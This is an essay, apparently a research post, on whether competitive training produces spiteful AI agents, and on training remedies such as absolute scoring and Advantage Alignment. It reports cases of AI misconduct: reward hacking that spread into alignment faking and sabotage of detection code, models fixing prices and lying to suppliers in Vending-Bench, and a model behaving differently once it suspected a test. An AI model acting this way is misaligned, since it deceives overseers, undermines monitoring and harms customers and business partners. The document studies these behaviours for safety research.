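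As the model learned to cheat, it began to do other things that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in about 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

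Learning to cheat can apparently lead to wider misconduct, but later results have been weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reproduced the effect only in part. In another experiment in 2026, models learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

This evidence is relevant to rank-seeking only by analogy, because the Anthropic model cheated a grader and had no rivals to beat. The tests covered deception and sabotage aimed at people, so they can't show whether the model would have accepted a loss to hurt a competitor.

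One of Anthropic's findings also suggests where the analogy might fail. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. So the wider misconduct seems to depend on whether the model learns the behaviour as a violation. In human writing, people who cheat in exams often do other bad things, but bluffing at poker is an accepted part of the game. Training a model to win games within the rules may therefore have little effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

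In other competitive training, the model's behavior looks more like cheating. A coding agent that gets ahead by deleting other attempts' files would expect its developers to forbid this. El and Zou's sellers also broke an instruction when they invented product details. If competition does produce wider hostility, this kind of training seems a more likely source than chess or Kuhn poker, though nobody appears to have tested this.

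### Agents that run competing businesses

Researchers have also observed trained models competing in simulated markets. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade with one another, but each receives its own score.

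The stated goal is therefore an absolute payoff. Rivals still affect that payoff because customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. An agent trying only to make money has reason both to hinder its rivals and to agree with them on high prices.

Some models tried to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to initiate collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

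A cartel harms customers but helps the other sellers, and a firm that cared only about its lead would break the agreement. If an agent joins a cartel and keeps to the agreement, this is some evidence that it doesn't strongly want to outrank the others. Only proposing a cartel is weaker evidence, since an agent might suggest high prices to undercut whoever agrees.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and in the same sentence described the plan as an opportunity to profit. Power over a rival's supplies is useful to an agent whose only goal is its bank balance, so the plan need not reflect a wish to dominate, though the wording sounds like one.

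Models also lied when they had no rivals. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting lower prices. In another, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35.

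Competition between sellers can't explain lies told in solo runs. Lying also wasn't necessary for success, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the September comparison, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The three new models earned less in the arena than alone, with GPT-6 Sol averaging $10,530 in the arena and $14,428 alone. Sellers who share a location would earn less even if they ignored each other, so the drop isn't evidence of sabotage.

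It is also unclear whether models treat the simulation as real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a post by Andon Labs describing how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. The model recalled details of the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed only small orders. Such an agent may be cautious because it thinks someone is grading it, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act in a real market. Misconduct is also hard to interpret, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may think its actions hurt nobody.

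Even if the models took the market seriously, their behaviour couldn't show the effect of competitive training, because Andon Labs tests finished products and doesn't control how they were made. Differences between versions, such as Opus 5.5's refusal to collude, suggest that a developer's choices matter but don't show which ones.

### The missing test

A brief search found no experiment that trained a language model on zero-sum games and later tested whether it would accept a loss to harm a rival when it had nothing to gain. Such an experiment may exist, but it isn't among the better-known studies. SPIRAL's tests, for instance, measured reasoning and skill at games.

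Researchers could base such an experiment on Piche and colleagues' work. They could train three copies of one model on the same games, rewarding the first for its own points, the second for its lead over the opponent and the third for both players' combined points. They could then offer each copy, and the original model, the chance to give up 1 point to destroy 5 of a stranger's points in an unrelated task.

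The copy trained on its own points would be needed to separate the effect of the relative reward from the effect of learning to be greedy. Suppose the original model chooses to do harm 2% of the time, the copy trained on its own points 5%, and the copy trained on its lead 20%. The relative reward then accounts for 15 percentage points of the increase. Comparing the copy trained on its lead with only the original would give 18 percentage points, including 3 from learning to be greedy.

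The training would require fairly few resources. Piche and colleagues used small open models, trained only a small set of added parameters and released their code. But a negative result from such models might not apply to larger ones, just as the grader-seeking found in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3.

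## How could training avoid rewarding harm to rivals?

Developers can take some precautions before that experiment is done, because they take little effort. Training rewards an agent for harming a rival, even when the agent gains nothing else from it, if success depends on a comparison and the agent can lower the score it is compared with. Removing either condition is enough to prevent this. Where both are needed, a developer can add a reward to counter the incentive to harm rivals.

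| Remedy | What it changes | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agents on absolute scores | Removes the comparison | Common for tasks done alone, but only proposed as a protection against spite |
| Rank agents only against others they never play | Removes the power to lower a competitor's score | Proposed for tournaments; one benchmark does something similar |
| Reward agents for others' success | Adds a counterweight | Yes, in games |
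| Advantage Alignment | Adds a reason to return favours | Yes, in small networks and language models |
| Replace contests with cooperative tasks | Removes the conflict | Yes, in safety training |
| Filter vengeful examples out of training data | Leaves less spite to imitate | Only proposed |

The trials measured cooperation, game scores or safe answers, not whether agents came to want their rivals to fail.

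### Scoring agents on their own results

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that developers select agents on absolute performance wherever the candidates interact. In Harvest, the apple-picking game, a tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim. If a developer copies the top scorer in each match, tagging a rival can help an agent get copied. If the developer instead copies every agent that averages at least 100 points, tagging only brings the tagger closer to missing that threshold.

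Training can easily end up comparing agents with each other again. If the pass mark is the population's average, an agent can lower it by hurting others. If thirty agents pass and the developer keeps only the top ten, those thirty are competing again. The developer could avoid this by drawing ten of the thirty at random, but progress would be slower because the draw ignores which agents are best.

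Rewarding agents for their absolute scores doesn't prevent ordinary greed. The models that learned to demand every coin were rewarded this way. It also can't help in a two-player zero-sum game, where any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

### Ranking agents against those they never meet

The simplest way to stop agents from lowering each other's scores is to keep them apart. For example, coding agents can't delete one another's files if each has its own copy of the folder.

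Oesterheld's split tournament, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is meant for tasks that require agents to interact. Suppose programs A, B and C play one another. B beats A by 30 points to 25 and C by 30 to 20, and A beats C by 25 to 20. In any match, A can give up 5 of its own points to lower its opponent's score by 20.

| Rule | Scores if A attacks nobody | Scores if A attacks B |
|---|---|---|
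| All three play one another and share one ranking | B 60, A 50, C 40 | A 45, B 40, C 40 |
| A and C play only B, and the organisers rank them only against each other | A 25, C 20 | A 20, C 20 |

Under the usual rule, the attack moves A from second place to first, even though A ends up with fewer points. Under the split, A loses its lead over C, because B's lost points no longer affect A's rank. If A and B were in the same group, they would never meet, so A couldn't attack the program ahead of it. A real tournament needs more than three entrants, since a program alone in its group wins automatically.

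Paying entrants for each point they score would also remove the incentive to harm rivals, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. It would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent this might bring the tournament under gambling law. Developers who train agents don't have this problem, because reward in training isn't money.

The split works only if nobody ranks programs across the two groups. Outsiders could run all the programs against one another and publish a single ranking, or call the highest scorer across both groups the real winner. If that brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to harm their opponents. Organisers could prevent score comparisons by publishing only ranks, but then readers wouldn't know whether second place was close.

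Oesterheld guesses that programs in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and that more complex games offer more. A large field does not always remove the incentive to harm rivals. If only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is nearly zero-sum however many others enter.

A developer could apply the same split to population-based training. Learners in one half of the population would play only learners in the other half, and the outer loop would copy strong learners over weak ones only within each half. This would not change a zero-sum reward in the inner loop, and the problem would return if the developer picked the single top scorer across both halves at the end.

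Melting Pot, a set of test games for groups of agents, already uses outside opponents. In its version of Harvest, five copies of a candidate share an orchard with two fixed agents that pick greedily. The candidate's score is the average return of its five copies. Candidates don't meet each other, so none can improve its standing by harming another.

### Rewarding others' success

If a relative reward is unavoidable, a developer can add some reward for benefiting others, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests. The size of this addition matters. In Schaffer's two-firm market, where the price is 12 minus total output, suppose that each agent's reward is

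own profit + *w* × rival's profit.

Two such agents settle at 12/(3 + *w*) units each. With a purely relative reward, *w* is −1, so each makes 6 units and earns nothing. Adding half the rival's profit to the reward raises *w* to −½, so each makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5. Adding all of it raises *w* to zero, which gives the Nash outcome of 4 units and a profit of 16 each. The agents reach the best joint outcome, 3 units and a profit of 18 each, only when *w* is 1. A small bonus for helping therefore reduces the reward for harm without removing it.

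Experiments support the general idea. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) varied how much agents in the game Cleanup cared about others' rewards. The agents contributed more to the group as their selfishness setting fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Earlier work produced cooperation in Cleanup and another game, Harvest, by scoring reward networks on a group's total points.

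But agents that always cooperate are easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained models to maximize both players' combined points in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game. These models averaged 49.9 points a round with each other but only 17.5 against greedy models, which got 50.6.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes a way to train agents that cooperate but are harder to exploit. The method is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent influences what other agents learn by how it treats them. This is possible because the other agents learn from the results of their actions.

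Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Leaving out some discounting that gives recent rounds more weight, Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

A₁ + β × (sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage in the current round and β sets the strength of the effect.

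Suppose β is 1, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent has done well so far and its past advantages add up to 2, the action counts as −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and becomes more likely. If its past advantages add up to −2, the same action counts as −7 and becomes less likely. With that same total of −2, an action with an advantage of −1 for the agent and −3 for the partner would count as −1 + (−2) × (−3) = 5. The method therefore trains agents to return favours, but also to punish their partners even at a loss to themselves.

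In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In Melting Pot's orchard, the best agent scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy baseline scores 1.

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

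| Pairing | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy models | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy model gets only 30.0 points against an Advantage Alignment model, so it would do better to cooperate. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to earn as much as it could against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate. A model trained in the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to mislead its opponent about which of them had the better hand.

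The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs on Olmo 3 broke down into malformed text. The language-model tests involved only two players. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which a developer has in self-play but wouldn't normally have for another company's system.

The Advantage Alignment formula may also succeed partly because it favours cooperation from the start. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), which applied the method to a game about climate investment, found a strong initial bias towards cooperation. This bias keeps agents from settling into mutual greed early in training. Duque and colleagues prove that the method preserves existing Nash equilibria, so it would not push agents out of mutual greed if they did settle there.

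Opponent shaping can also be used to harm opponents. Segura et al. (2026), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a different algorithm and found that language models could steer opponents into outcomes that left them open to exploitation.

### Replacing the contest

When developers use a zero-sum game to teach a skill, the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends looking for other tasks that select for the same abilities without selecting for spite. It would also remove games like Chicken from training, since they can reward spite as a commitment.

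Safety training provides a test of replacing a contest. Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. They can train it against an attacker model that earns reward when it fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, instead pair the model with an adviser that comments on its draft answers. The model earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the adviser's reward is

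model's reward after the advice − model's reward before it.

An adviser earns 1 point for advice that turns a bad answer into a good one and loses 1 point for advice that spoils a good answer. It can't gain by sabotaging the first draft, because it sees only the finished draft.

Unsafe answers on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on another test fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The adviser keeps advising the model after training, so these figures measure the two together. The method also has no attacker that learns to find new weaknesses.

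### When adversarial training is useful

The lack of such an attacker is the main argument for keeping some contests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both attacker and defender in a largely zero-sum game. The attacker rewrites a request to provoke either a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and the defender responds.

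In the idealised version of the game, a plain refusal earns the defender zero. If some prompt reliably drew a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better to refuse. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender therefore answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. Real training doesn't reach this equilibrium, but it reduced one 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers to a set of adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training against a fixed set of attacks reduced the rate only to 50.5%.

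Training against a defender that was also learning improved the attacks too, by making them more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attempts, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, accept the need for an attacker but argue that its reward shouldn't simply be the negative of the defender's. With that reward, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker only for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one.

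They also use separate models for the two roles, partly because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. Separating the roles could limit spite too. The attacker still gains from the defender's failures, but the model the public uses never trains as an attacker. In the self-play version, the same parameters learn both roles.

*MAGIC* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender with different objectives, and reports safer models that mostly keep their helpfulness. But *DACE* (2026), which builds on *MAGIC*, warns that in such training the attacker can settle on a few kinds of attack while the defender forgets how to resist earlier ones.

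The Center on Long-Term Risk explicitly makes an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors because only one can win. A developer could still limit the harm by letting debaters affect each other only through what they say to the judge.

### Would agents without spite be easy to exploit?

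On Alger's lake, a visibly spiteful fisher did well because her partner gave way. An AI system known to lack spite might likewise get worse deals from ruthless competitors. This would be a real loss if the system shared human values and its competitors did not.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this risk but expects it to be small, because other agents would have to notice that the system was less spiteful and change their behaviour in response. They may not know what shaped its preferences, or they may have already committed to a bargaining strategy. The Center also thinks reducing spite matters most if alignment fails. In that case, the system wouldn't share human values, so people would lose less if it got a bad deal.

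The first reply is weaker if developers publish their training methods or if AI systems can inspect one another. The second doesn't apply to a system that shares human values. A better answer may be that resisting exploitation doesn't require spite. Advantage Alignment models lost little to greedy partners because they stopped cooperating with them, which an agent can do without valuing a partner's losses.

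A cooperative agent needs to be willing to respond to how others behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that others can exploit an agent committed to an inflexible cooperative policy. It also warns that the ability to make credible commitments makes threats and extortion more effective, so a developer can't simply make agents as unyielding as possible.

### Telling deterrence from spite

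If agents must sometimes punish, an agent that harms another at a loss to itself isn't necessarily spiteful. In one exchange from *neuralFOMO* (2025), the model Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first. After its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to reduce the opponent's score. The paper calls this spite, but it could also have been an attempt to discourage further aggression.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by varying the situation. An agent that punishes only to deter should harm a partner only after a provocation, and only if the partner or an onlooker might behave better as a result. A vengeful agent would retaliate even in a final, unobserved meeting. An agent that generally dislikes others' success wouldn't need a provocation. The earlier test, in which an agent could accept a loss to hurt a stranger it would never meet again, would detect only this last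 kind of agent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk counts vengefulness as a form of spite, which raises a difficulty for Advantage Alignment because its formula can reward retaliation even in the last round of a game. Such retaliation makes sense in training, where the partner will play many more games and can learn from the punishment. But an agent that kept the habit after training might punish a stranger when doing so could no longer deter anyone. The experiments by Piche and colleagues used repeated games, so they don't show whether this happens.

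Developers could also check how severe a punishment is and when it ends. In one game that Piche and colleagues describe, a model responded to a greedy partner by making a greedy demand in round 7, then cooperated again in round 9 after the partner had done so. Partners should sometimes make greedy demands during training, because an agent whose partners always cooperate never learns whether its punishments are excessive.
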